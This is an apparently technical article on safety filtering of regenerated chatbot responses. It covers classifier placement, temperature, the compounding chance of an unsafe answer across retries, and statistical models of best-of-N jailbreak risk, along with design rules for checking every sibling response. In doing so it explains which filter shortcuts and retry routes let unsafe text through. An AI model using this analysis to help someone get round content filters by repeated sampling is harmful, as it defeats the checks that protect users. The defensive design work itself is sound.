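# Regenerated chatbot responses: how safety filters should treat them and how to limit repeated attempts

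## What happens when a response is regenerated

Most chatbots let users regenerate a response, which means asking for a new response to a message they have already sent. Users can do this by pressing a button, sending the message again, or using an API (the interface by which other software calls the model). Each response to the message counts as one attempt, and the alternatives are called sibling responses. Because the model picks its words partly at random, siblings often differ in phrasing, and sometimes one declines the request while another answers it. This is a problem for operators of safety filters because each new attempt gives the filters another chance to miss something.

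### From message to reply

When a user sends a message, the application adds it to the conversation so far and sends off the whole text. In many services, an input classifier reads the text first. Safety classifiers like this one are separate models that judge whether a text breaks a policy and flag it if they decide it does. If the input classifier flags the text, the request usually stops there and the chat model never runs. Otherwise, the chat model writes a response, an output classifier reads it, and the application displays the response if it passes.

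Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes this arrangement for Azure OpenAI, its paid service for accessing OpenAI's models. Classifiers rate both the prompt and the response for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, using four levels from safe to high.

Many deployments have fewer checks than that. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters on Gemini models from version 2.5 onwards are off by default, although built-in protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, always run. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's main interfaces, lists moderation of input and output as an optional setting. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request completes without it, and the application can detect this only by checking for an error message in the details of the response. When an application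 streams a response, showing it piece by piece as the model writes it, the user may have read the opening before the filter stops the rest.

### Why the second answer can differ from the first

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token that could come next, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the scores matter. If token *i* has score *zᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, the probability of drawing it is

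P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and at zero the software always picks that token. Suppose a reply can open with either a refusal or an answer, and the refusal's opening scores two points higher. The answer's opening is then chosen about 12% of the time at temperature 1 and about 0.1% of the time at 0.3. The opening strongly affects the rest of the reply because the model generates each token based on the ones before it.

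In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request changes between refusal, partial answer and full answer. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets to four small open models, twenty times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that fix the sequence of random draws) at each. Another language model then classified the 70,080 responses. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests drew more than one kind of response over the twenty tries. For Llama 3.1 8B, the five tries at temperature 1.0 produced more than one kind of response to 23.6% of the requests. At temperature 0 the figure was still 5.1%, which Larsen attributes partly to graphics processors sometimes rounding the same sum differently and partly to inconsistent labelling by the judging model.

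In these percentages, a change from a refusal to a partial answer counts as much as a change to a full one. Responses to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while responses to requests about self-harm (only 15 requests) hardly varied. A higher temperature made the responses less predictable but not more compliant overall. The share of full answers was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, possibly because the models wrote less coherently there. Larsen tested no model larger than 12 billion parameters, and the rates for large commercial models could be quite different.

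Setting the temperature to zero would make a regenerate button return much the same answer each time, which defeats its purpose. Some models also no longer support the setting. LiteLLM, a gateway to many companies' models, advises its users to leave temperature unset for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI rejects requests that include it, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores it. OpenAI's interface has a seed parameter, but OpenAI has deprecated it and never guaranteed that it would produce identical results.

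### What a retry sends to the model

When a user presses the retry button, the model should receive exactly the same input as before and sample a new response that replaces the original, according to *Response regeneration* (2025), a page in Amazon Web Services' Cloudscape Design System guidelines for web interfaces. If the conversation has already continued, the system should remove every message after the regenerated response. An answer to *How can i implement regenerate button in my custom chatgpt* on Microsoft's developer forum describes the same approach, in which the button sends another request with the same message.

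The new context therefore omits the earlier reply, even if it was a refusal, so the input for a twentieth attempt is identical to the input for the first. Filters may also keep no record of earlier attempts. Microsoft states that it does not store prompts or responses for content filtering. Google's *Safety and content filters* explains that when a filter on Google Cloud blocks a response, it empties the field that held the text and gives the model no feedback.

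Some services do keep records outside this path. Microsoft separately monitors for signs of abuse, and OpenAI lets developers attach a stable identifier to each of their users so that it can detect people who may be breaking its policies. Both companies could in principle detect a long run of retries this way, but neither company's page mentions counting attempts at a single message.

Not every product follows the usual design. Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* describes a menu that offers "Add Details" and "More Concise" next to "Try Again" and passes the choice to the model as feedback, so the new input differs from the old one. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT explains where to find the retry icon but not what text the model then receives. A designer who builds on someone else's chat product should test what the model receives on a retry.

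Cloudscape Design System treats typing "try again" into the chat, unlike regenerating, as a new message. The model interprets it in the context of the conversation, which normally still includes the earlier reply. GitLab's *Manual Retry for Duo Chat Responses*, a design proposal for a coding assistant, suggests adding a retry button partly because the model may take the typed words literally or drift from what the user first meant. A safety advantage of typing is that the model and any classifier that reads the whole conversation can see an earlier refusal.

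### Five ways to get another answer

The retry button is the most visible way to regenerate a response, and products restrict it differently. Gemini's consumer app offers it only on the latest response, according to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* says that users can retry any response in a conversation, though users in an earlier forum thread, *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses Once A New Message*, complained that they could retry only the newest one. These rules change often enough that a safety design should not depend on them.

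A user can also edit the message and resend it. Changing even a comma technically makes the input new, so a system that recognises repeats only by exact text will treat it as a first attempt. In Claude, editing an earlier message creates a branch that continues the conversation separately, and Anthropic recommends this as a way to experiment. ChatGPT also keeps both versions. Gemini overwrote the old message and its reply when checked in May 2026, according to Artificial Ideas' *What the Edit Button Actually Does in ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026). That page is weak evidence because an AI model drafted it, and it notes that Gemini's behaviour had changed only weeks before. Branches raise a separate safety question once a service has ended a conversation.

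When a user repeats a request in a new chat, it arrives without the earlier history, and any record the service attached to the old conversation does not carry over. ChatGPT also has an in-between option, "Branch in a new chat", which opens a new chat that continues from a chosen point in the old one.

Developers have been able to get several candidate responses faster by asking for them in one API request. In OpenAI's older interface, the parameter *n* sets the number of candidates. Microsoft's documentation includes an example in which one candidate is returned as ordinary text and another is marked as filtered, so a flag on one does not block the other. A 2024 version of Google's Gemini documentation likewise describes separate safety ratings for each candidate. OpenAI is retiring the option. Its newer models reject the parameter, and its newer Responses API returns only one generation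 per request, though developers can still send the same request repeatedly.

The application may also retry without the user asking. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* advises developers to configure their software to automatically send a request to another Claude model when the first model's classifier declines it, so the user may never see the refusal. The service then makes two attempts for one user request, and a limit that counts only button presses would miss the second.

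### Why people ask again

Users mostly regenerate a response because the first answer was not good enough. In *Restore previous-version toggles after Retry / Try again in ChatGPT Web*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes retrying during academic revision, coding, translation and document analysis. The user explains that the first answer is often partly useful and that different attempts contain different good passages, so they want to compare them and merge the best parts. Cloudscape gives the example of a user who sees a reply turning too technical, stops it halfway and asks for another. GitLab's example is a programmer whose assistant has misunderstood the request. Users also regenerate answers that contain factual errors or broken code.

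Some users regenerate a response because the model refused by mistake. For example, a pharmacist asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous, the model declines, and the pharmacist presses retry in the reasonable hope of an answer. In the logs, this looks the same as someone retrying in the hope that the model will slip: a sensitive message, a refusal, and another attempt. The product documentation gives no figures for how many regenerations are of either kind. But when the retry button is available to everyone, any rule about it will probably affect many people who are just fixing a paragraph, and some whom the model should have answered the first time.

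### Refusals and blocks

A user may get no answer for any of three reasons. In a refusal, the chat model writes a reply that declines the request. In a blocked input, a classifier flags the request and the chat model writes nothing. In a blocked output, a classifier stops a response that the chat model has written. These can look much alike on the screen, and companies use different terms for them. Anthropic, for example, uses "refusal" for both a classifier's intervention and the model's own reply.

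A model's own refusal normally reaches the application as plain text, although OpenAI's interface has a separate field for it. Blocks carry technical signals, which vary by service. (In web traffic, code 400 marks a rejected request and code 200 a successful one.)

| Service | Blocked input | Blocked output |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Error 400 | Code 200, finish reason "content_filter" |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | A block reason, no response text | Finish reason "SAFETY", response text removed |
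| Gemini API | Error 400 | Error 400 |
| Claude API | Error 400 if input or copyright validation fails | Code 200, stop reason "refusal" |

The Gemini API uses the error code "safety" for both blocked inputs and blocked responses, so an application cannot tell from the code which one occurred. The Claude API returns a classifier's refusal as a successful response, and Anthropic warns that developers who monitor only error rates will miss it.

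The effect of regenerating a response depends on whether the model refused, an input classifier blocked the prompt, or an output classifier blocked the response. After a refusal, the model samples a new response, which may comply. An input classifier should give the same result for the same text, so retrying a blocked prompt achieves little until the user rewords it, as Microsoft and Google invite users to do in their error messages. After a blocked output, the classifier checks a new text, which may be harmless or may be unsafe in a way the classifier fails to catch.

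### Three decisions for the designer

The designer of a regenerate function must first decide whether to run the output classifier separately on each alternative response to a message, and whether to run the input classifier on the message again or reuse its earlier result.

The designer must also decide what to store about earlier attempts. A plain retry looks like a first request, so an earlier refusal or flag can affect how the service handles the retry only if it was saved with the message, the conversation or the account.

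OpenAI lets ChatGPT Plus and Go subscribers send up to 160 GPT-5.5 messages every three hours. This is a rate limit, which caps requests per unit of time regardless of their content. A regeneration limit is a safety measure that caps attempts at one message or in one conversation. How many attempts it should allow depends on how quickly the chance of an unsafe answer grows with each attempt.

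## How the chance of an unsafe answer grows with each attempt

A model may answer a message unsafely on some attempts and not others. The share of attempts that produce an unsafe response is the message's unsafe-draft rate, p. An output classifier checks each response, and its miss rate, m, is the share of unsafe responses it wrongly passes. An unsafe response that reaches the user is a leak. The chance of a leak on any one attempt is p × m, because the model must write an unsafe response and the classifier must miss it.

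### The compounding formula

One attempt stays clean with probability 1 − pm. If attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances for the next, N attempts in a row all stay clean with probability (1 − pm)^N. The chance of at least one leak is the remainder:

P(leak within N attempts) = 1 − (1 − pm)^N

Suppose p is 2% and m is 5%, so each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak. The chance of at least one leak is 1.0% over 10 attempts, 9.5% over 100, and 63% over 1,000. While this chance is small, it stays close to N × pm, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles it. As it gets larger, it grows more slowly because some runs contain several leaks. A run of 1,000 attempts produces one leak on average, but 37% of such runs produce none.

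Without the classifier, the same message would give the user an unsafe response within 10 attempts 18% of the time and within 100 attempts 87% of the time. Because p and m appear in the formula only as the product pm, halving the model's rate of unsafe drafts lowers the chance of an unsafe response as much as halving the classifier's miss rate.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* for a model without a filter, where a 1% chance of an unsafe answer per attempt becomes about 60% after 90 attempts. They caution that the formula may not hold when a user adapts to each reply or when requests vary in difficulty. The second caveat matters a great deal for regeneration.

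### When attempts are not independent

If an input classifier always gives the same text the same verdict, retrying a blocked message will never get it through. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of unsafe messages. The 90% it blocks never produce an unsafe answer, and the rest follow the formula above. Across all unsafe messages, the chance of an unsafe answer after 1,000 attempts is then 6.3%, compared with 63% without the classifier, and no number of retries can raise it above 10%.

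This protection depends on the classifier giving the same message the same verdict every time. Some classifiers are language models that sample their output, so they can give different verdicts on the same text. Larsen used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to label responses and left its temperature at the default. It gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical responses from Llama 3.1 8B and to 3.61% of identical pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B. An input classifier that was inconsistent in this way would give a repeated message extra chances to get through.

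An output classifier checks a new text on every attempt, so its mistakes look more like independent events, but they may still cluster. A classifier that is weak in one language or on one topic will probably miss most unsafe responses to a message of that kind. The table compares two imaginary classifiers with the same overall miss rate of 5%, again with p at 2%. The first misses unsafe responses at random. The second misses every unsafe response to one message in 20 and catches all the others.

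| Attempts | Random misses | Clustered misses, average over all messages | Clustered misses, the message it always misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 18% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.3% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.0% | almost 100% |

A test that draws one response per message cannot tell these classifiers apart. The expected number of leaks is also the same, at one per message over 1,000 attempts. With clustered misses, however, all the leaks come from one message in 20, at about 20 leaks each. Fewer messages ever leak, but for those that do, the classifier provides effectively no protection. An operator can find out which case is closer to the truth by checking whether misses are concentrated in responses to the same few messages.

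The service itself can also make attempts dependent on one another. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) treats each response as an independent trial but notes that shared model state, temporary serving effects and rate limiting may correlate the results. Error margins calculated as if the attempts were independent would then be too narrow. In the extreme case, a service that fixed the random seed and generated text deterministically would return the same response every time, so N attempts would carry the same risk as one attempt.

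### What researchers found by asking again

In Larsen's experiment, described in the previous section, 18% to 28% of harmful requests drew more than one kind of response over twenty tries. The October 2026 version of the study also compares the five responses to each request at the same temperature. Averaged over the models, they disagreed for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and for 19.4% at temperature 1.0. The increase was much smaller for some models, such as Gemma 3 12B (from 4.9% to 12.6%), than for others, such as Qwen 2.5 7B (from 9.2% to 22.8%).

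Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses fall into the same category. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and 20% of misinformation requests. Of the responses to the copyright requests, 46% were full answers. Larsen grouped the requests by topic after the experiment, using keywords, so the boundaries are rough. Still, instability seems to be concentrated where it is debatable whether the model should refuse, so a service concerned mainly with weapons or self-harm should not assume the overall rate applies to it.

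Some of the changes come from the judging model. Claude 3.5 Haiku and a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed on 89.1% of the responses they both labeled. When Larsen kept only the responses they agreed on, the share of requests with mixed verdicts fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. The drop reflects more than judge error, because the filter also removes responses that really are borderline. Counting partial answers as refusals also lowers the average share of requests with mixed verdicts, from 24.9% to 11.4%. The lower figure is more relevant to an operator who worries only about full answers.

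To recover the majority verdict in safety tests, Larsen advises drawing one response per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, five at higher ones and ten when mixing temperatures. In the mixed-temperature data for Llama 3.1 8B, one response matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time and ten matched it 97.8%.

The majority verdict across repeated responses is the wrong measure when users can regenerate. If a model refuses a request 19 times in 20, the majority verdict is refusal, but a user who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one response that isn't a refusal. Twenty tries also reveal little about rare failures, because a request that gets an unsafe response once in a thousand attempts will get twenty safe ones in a row 98% of the time. Larsen calculates that the typical request that got a full answer at least once in twenty tries would need only two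 tries to get one, but this leaves out every request that got none.

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B up to 100 times each, without rewording them. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. None of the requests succeeded with a single response. With 100 responses per request, half succeeded according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. All 50 succeeded according to keyword matching, but this method counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and some of the responses were incoherent or off topic.

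The gap between 50% and 100% shows that a judge's errors compound as a model's do. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of refusals as unsafe, it has a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake over 100 refusals of one request, which would count the request as a success. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the whole procedure, including the step that picks one response out of many.

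The largest of these experiments had 10,000 tries per request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models at temperature 1.0, with the same wording and settings each time. For comparison, they also drew one response at temperature 0 (greedy decoding).

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one greedy try | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 tries |
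|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A language model also judged these responses. If it wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one "harmful" response in 10,000 tries, even from a perfectly safe model. The low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that the judge errs less often than that, at least on refusals written in their style. Where the other models very rarely gave a harmful response, some of those responses may still be false alarms.

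Models that seem about equally safe on one try can differ after many. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B tie on one try with greedy decoding, but Llama produces harmful responses to more requests once the number of tries passes about 1,000. Phi-4 looks only slightly safer than either on a single try but far safer after 10,000. An operator who chooses between models using a single-response test could therefore pick the less safe one for a product with unlimited retries.

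Broadwater's study tested GPT-4o, a commercial model, and three open models. It drew 100 responses at temperature 0 to each of about 90 prompts in 18 risk categories. For every model, the share of prompts with no failure was lower than in a test with three responses per prompt. But Broadwater counts any unsafe or incoherent response as a failure. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, the failure rate was 7.8% by that definition and 1.3% when counting only harmful text, because most of the failures were gibberish.

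Raising the temperature to 0.8 made little difference to the failure rates of GPT-4o and two of the open models, but GPT-OSS's rate fell from about 8% to about 3%. In Larsen's data, full answers were also rarest at the highest temperature. A lower temperature makes sibling responses more alike, but these results give little reason to expect that it lowers p.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and none of these studies tested a current frontier model. Three tested only open models, without the filters a commercial service would add. The percentages from the four studies are therefore a poor guide to any particular product, but risk should accumulate over attempts in a similar way.

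### Why one average rate misleads

The results of Angell and colleagues show that some requests are far riskier than others, even for the same model, so a single value of p cannot fit all requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully on the greedy try, while 26% of the requests got no harmful response in 10,000 tries.

Wording alone can move a request from one end of this range to the other. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in eight million in the original wording and 28% in the riskiest paraphrase. The researchers estimated such tiny probabilities indirectly because counting harmful answers that rare would take too many responses. As a check, they sampled directly from high-risk paraphrases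 and got harmful responses in fewer tries. An edited message should therefore count as a first attempt with a new and unknown p, even if its meaning has hardly changed.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences with a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Let θ be the chance that one attempt at a given request succeeds in drawing an unsafe response. In a system without an output classifier, θ is the same as p. The model assumes that θ varies across requests with density proportional to

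θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1)

where α and β are positive numbers that set the shape. The average rate is α / (α + β). When α is below 1 and β is above 1, the curve piles up near zero, so most requests almost never succeed and a few succeed often.

For a request with rate θ, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that have still produced nothing unsafe after N attempts:

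Γ(α+β) Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α+β+N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. In simpler terms, if a request has failed j times, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is α / (α + β + j), which shrinks as failures accumulate.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in their simulations, which makes the average rate 9%. The table uses these values as an illustration. Its last column shows the results with an added output classifier that misses 5% of unsafe responses at random.

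| Attempts at one request | Every request has the average rate | Rates vary between requests | Rates vary, and a classifier misses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% | 4% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% | 28% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 89% | 66% |

The second and third columns start at the same value and then separate because the easy requests succeed early, leaving the harder ones. After ten failures, the chance of success on the next attempt is 2.8%, and after 100 failures it is 0.4%. The chance falls because repeated failure is evidence that the request is one of the harder ones, while the model being attacked stays the same.

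Using the average therefore overstates how many requests will eventually succeed and understates how long the risk keeps growing. If every request had the average rate, 95% would have succeeded after 32 attempts. When rates vary, reaching 95% takes about 6,600 attempts. The average also doesn't show which requests succeed on the first or second try, and a limit on regeneration can do little about those.

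Feng and colleagues compare repeated attempts at one request with attempts that each use a new, randomly chosen request. The average is the right number for the second case because every attempt has the average chance of success, and 100 attempts produce at least one unsafe response more than 99.9% of the time. An operator who measures one response per request can use the result to predict total failures across similar traffic, but not what happens when one user retries one message 100 times.

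The classifier in the last column lets through only one unsafe response in 20, so it takes about 20 times as many attempts to reach the same risk (1,000 instead of 50, for example). If its misses cluster on certain messages, as described earlier, the third column shows the risk for those messages instead.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

Testing every request 1,000 times is expensive, and the Beta model offers a shortcut. For large N, the share of requests with at least one unsafe response is approximately

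1 − [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the approximation gives 73% at 100 attempts, against an exact value of 74%. The speed of growth depends on α. Halving the share of requests that have not yet succeeded takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is 5.7 times as many when α is 0.4. A smaller α means slower growth at large N. (One remark in the paper states the opposite, but it conflicts with the paper's own formula.)

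To use this in practice, a tester draws n responses to each request and counts the unsafe ones. Software then finds the values of α and β under which those counts would be most probable. The version of the estimator that Feng and colleagues found most accurate in most cases starts from the share of requests that succeeded within n attempts and extends it with the fitted α:

predicted share at N = 1 − (1 − share at n) × (n / N)^α

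If 74% of requests succeeded within 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.4, the predicted success rate for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.26 × 0.40, or about 90%. The exact value in the table is 89%.

Estimating each request's rate from its own 100 tries and putting that rate into the compounding formula gives predictions that are too low. A request with no unsafe responses in 100 tries gets an estimated rate of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never produce one. Using one average rate for all requests instead makes the predictions too high. The Beta model avoids both errors by using the results for all requests to estimate how many of the apparent zeros are really small positive rates.

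Attack research has found that repeated sampling raises success rates against both open and commercial models. Feng and colleagues tested their estimator on such attacks, using 159 harmful requests and twelve combinations of three attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. They drew 10,000 responses to each request, but the estimator used only 100 of them to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Its predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for the request-by-request method. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve results average 1.66.) In the worst case, it predicted 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. The estimator tends to underestimate, so a cautious operator should leave some margin above its prediction.

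Spreading the tests over many requests gives a more precise estimate of α than repeating each request many times. In a simulation with 10,000 total responses, the estimate was most precise with about ten responses to each of 1,000 requests.

The assumption of a Beta distribution does not always hold. It passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the twelve combinations, and it fit poorly where unusually many requests had rates close to zero or one. The fitted values of α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, so a value from one system and set of requests should not be used for another. The attempts also used attack tools that altered the prompts, whereas a regenerate button resends the same message. Designers of a regenerate function could use the same method but would have to fit it to plain retries. Cost kept the researchers from testing the most expensive frontier models, such as GPT-5.2.

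The basic model also implies that every request eventually succeeds, since no request in it has a success rate of exactly zero. Feng and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the predicted share of successful requests by 1 − π, where π is the share of requests that can never succeed. A deterministic input classifier creates such requests. If it blocks 90% of unsafe messages, π is at least 0.9, and the predicted share levels off at 10% or lower.

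The same model shows how much earlier attempts can reveal about a message. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the estimated chance that the next attempt produces an unsafe response is 2.8% if none of the first ten did, 9.7% if one did, and 24% if three did. An output classifier's flags on sibling responses are therefore evidence about the message itself, and a service that doesn't record them loses that evidence on every retry.

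## Checking every alternative response

The output classifier should check every regenerated response, because each one is new text that the verdict on an earlier response doesn't cover. For example, the model may refuse on the first attempt and answer in full on the second, in which case the first verdict applies only to the refusal.

A plain retry doesn't change the user's message, so the service can reuse the input classifier's result as long as the conversation, the classifier and its settings haven't changed. If the user edits the message, the service needs to check it again.

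### What the shortcuts let through

An operator who wants to save time or money might check only the first response, or only the user's message. The table shows the chance of at least one leak with each shortcut, averaged over unsafe messages. It uses the previous section's figures: an unsafe-draft rate of 2%, an output classifier that misses 5% of unsafe drafts at random, and a consistent input classifier that misses 10% of unsafe messages.

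| What the service checks | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| The first response only | 0.1% | 17% | 86% |
| The message only | 0.2% | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Every response | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| The message and every response | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Checking only the first response protects people who never press retry. After ten attempts it is barely better than having no classifier.

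Checking only the message gives a much lower average risk, and after 100 attempts that average is lower than when every response is checked. But all the leaks come from the one unsafe message in ten that the input classifier let through, and for those messages the risk is the same as with no filter.

The table also leaves out harmless messages that draw an unsafe response. An input classifier should pass these, so only a check on the output can catch the result. In a long conversation, the latest message may contain very little for the classifier to assess. By default, Microsoft checks the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If that message is "now do the next part", the filter has almost nothing to go on, while the model is using the whole conversation.

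A service can also skip checks by accident. Microsoft lets an application choose a filter configuration for a single request, which overrides the usual one. Google lets an application send safety settings with each request, and any category left out uses the default, which is off for recent models. If a programmer writes separate code for the retry button and forgets these settings, retries will run under a different filter from first attempts. Using the same code for both avoids this.

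### What the checks cost

Microsoft estimates that its filters add about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they scan text. Checking both the message and the response would add 100 to 200 milliseconds to a retry, and reusing the earlier result for the message would save half of that. The delay is small if the model takes several seconds to write its answer. For high-volume services, Microsoft suggests starting with only the essential filters and monitoring the delay.

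Every alternative response has to be generated as well as checked, so the check adds about the same percentage to the computing power needed for the tenth attempt as for the first. If 5% of a service's responses are regenerated, skipping the check on them saves about 5% of the computing power used by the output classifier. Those responses probably include a higher proportion of sensitive messages than the rest, because some people retry after a refusal.

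When an application requests several candidates together, the service can check them at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest check. Separate requests are less efficient. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer complains that each one processes the same prompt again. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, customers also pay for blocked attempts, both for the prompt and for whatever the model wrote before the filter stopped it.

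### When the classifier flags one of several responses

When a service checks every alternative response and flags one, it must still decide what to do with the others. It can judge each response on its own, withhold the whole set, or lower the threshold for flagging the rest.

Suppose a user asks why people shouldn't mix cleaning products, and the application requests three candidate responses. The classifier estimates the probability that each is unsafe and flags any response with a probability of 0.80 or higher.

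- Response A explains the danger and what to do after exposure. It scores 0.15.
- Response B explains how to produce a toxic gas on purpose. It scores 0.92.
- Response C lists which products react and what they give off. It scores 0.60.

| Rule | What the user sees | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each response alone | A and C | One response was withheld and two were fine, so another try might work |
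| Withhold the whole set | Nothing | At least one response was flagged, but not which |
| Lower the threshold to 0.53 after a flag | A | Two responses were withheld, but not that C would have passed on its own |

The last column assumes the application marks withheld responses. If it silently drops them, a user who sees A and C may not know that B existed.

#### Where the lower threshold comes from

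An unsafe sibling is evidence that the message tends to draw unsafe responses. In the Beta model from the previous section, with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the chance that any one response is unsafe is 9%. Once one sibling has turned out to be unsafe, the chance for the next is

(α + 1) / (α + β + 1) = 1.4 / 5.4 ≈ 26%

In odds, meaning the chance that a response is unsafe divided by the chance that it is safe, this is a rise from 0.10 to 0.35, or a factor of 3.5. The service can apply the same factor to a classifier score *s*:

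adjusted odds = 3.5 × s / (1 − s)

Response C's score of 60% gives odds of 1.5. The adjustment raises the odds to 5.25, or a probability of 84%, which is above the 80% threshold. Response A rises from 15% to 38% and still passes. Adjusting every score this way has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 80% to 53%.

This calculation works only if the scores are accurate probabilities for an average message and the flag on B was correct. I worry less about a mistaken flag in the cleaning products case than in the case of the pharmacist who asks about dangerous doses.

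Making the filter stricter with the remaining responses after each flag may hide harmless ones, because harmless questions about medicines may repeatedly trigger false flags. An operator should measure how many harmless responses this rule hides before adopting it.

#### Withholding the whole set

This rule prevents a leak only when the classifier misses one unsafe response and flags another response in the same set. The next table shows the chance of a leak from a set of three responses for a classifier that misses 5% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, both at random.

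| Unsafe-draft rate | Judge each response alone | Withhold the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.30% | 0.28% |
| 20% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 7.3% | 1.9% |

At a rate of 2%, the classifier rarely flags another response in the same set as a missed one, so the rule rarely helps. It also hides about 3% of sets in which every response is harmless. If the classifier's misses cluster on certain messages, the rule fails on those messages because the classifier flags none of the alternative responses.

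The rule also requires the service to have all the responses before it shows any. With a retry button, the user has usually read response A before response B exists, so withdrawing A then achieves little. The service can still apply a lower threshold to later responses, but it then has to store the flag.

Judging each response alone is a sensible default for most products. The lower threshold is worth considering for categories where one missed unsafe response could do serious harm. Withholding the whole set makes sense only if unsafe drafts are common and wrongly withholding a harmless set matters little.

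### How Azure OpenAI and Gemini treat several candidates

Azure OpenAI checks each candidate response separately and marks only the ones it flags. It already did this in October 2024, according to *Content filtering*, an older version of Microsoft's documentation. A filtered candidate normally comes back empty, but a long one occasionally includes some text, so an application should discard any text in a marked candidate.

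Microsoft's filter can report a severity level even for candidates it doesn't block, so developers who want a stricter rule could hide any candidate rated "low" when the filter has blocked one of its siblings. The odds calculation above does not apply to these levels, because they describe how severe the content is, not how likely it is to be unsafe.

Gemini's older interface also checks candidates separately. According to Google's *GenerateContentResponse*, it returns either all the requested candidates or none, and returns none only if something was wrong with the prompt. A blocked candidate stays in the list without its text but with its safety ratings, which an application could use to apply its own rule. Google returns no ratings when the filter is set to "off".

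Google, like OpenAI, is moving away from requests for several candidates. Its cloud reference still documents them, but the developer in *Massive Regression* found that preview versions of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro reject them. Google has also made the Interactions API its default, as The Decoder reports in *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents*. In the examples in Google's *Migrating to the Interactions API*, the API returns a sequence of steps instead of a list of candidates, and a blocked response makes the whole interaction fail.

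If developers have to request each alternative separately, the application must track which responses answer the same message. Giving every attempt to answer a message the same identifier would let the application apply a rule to the whole set.

### Text that appears before the flag

Streaming a response requires a choice between showing text sooner and checking it first. By default, Azure OpenAI collects a chunk of the response, checks it, and then releases it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a similar default for Amazon Bedrock, the company's service for running models, and the delay it causes.

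Microsoft also offers an asynchronous filter, which shows text immediately and checks it afterwards. It guarantees a flag within about 1,000 characters of the offending content, or roughly 170 English words, which is enough for a short set of instructions. Microsoft recommends the default filter for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous filter for uses such as internal development tools, where the application can remove text it has already shown.

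Regeneration makes the asynchronous filter riskier. In the earlier example, checking every response before display keeps the chance of a leak over ten attempts to 1.0%. If the user sees part of each unsafe response before the filter flags it, the chance of seeing some unsafe text is 18%, the same as with no filter. An application that streams first attempts this way could still hold back retries until the filter has checked them.

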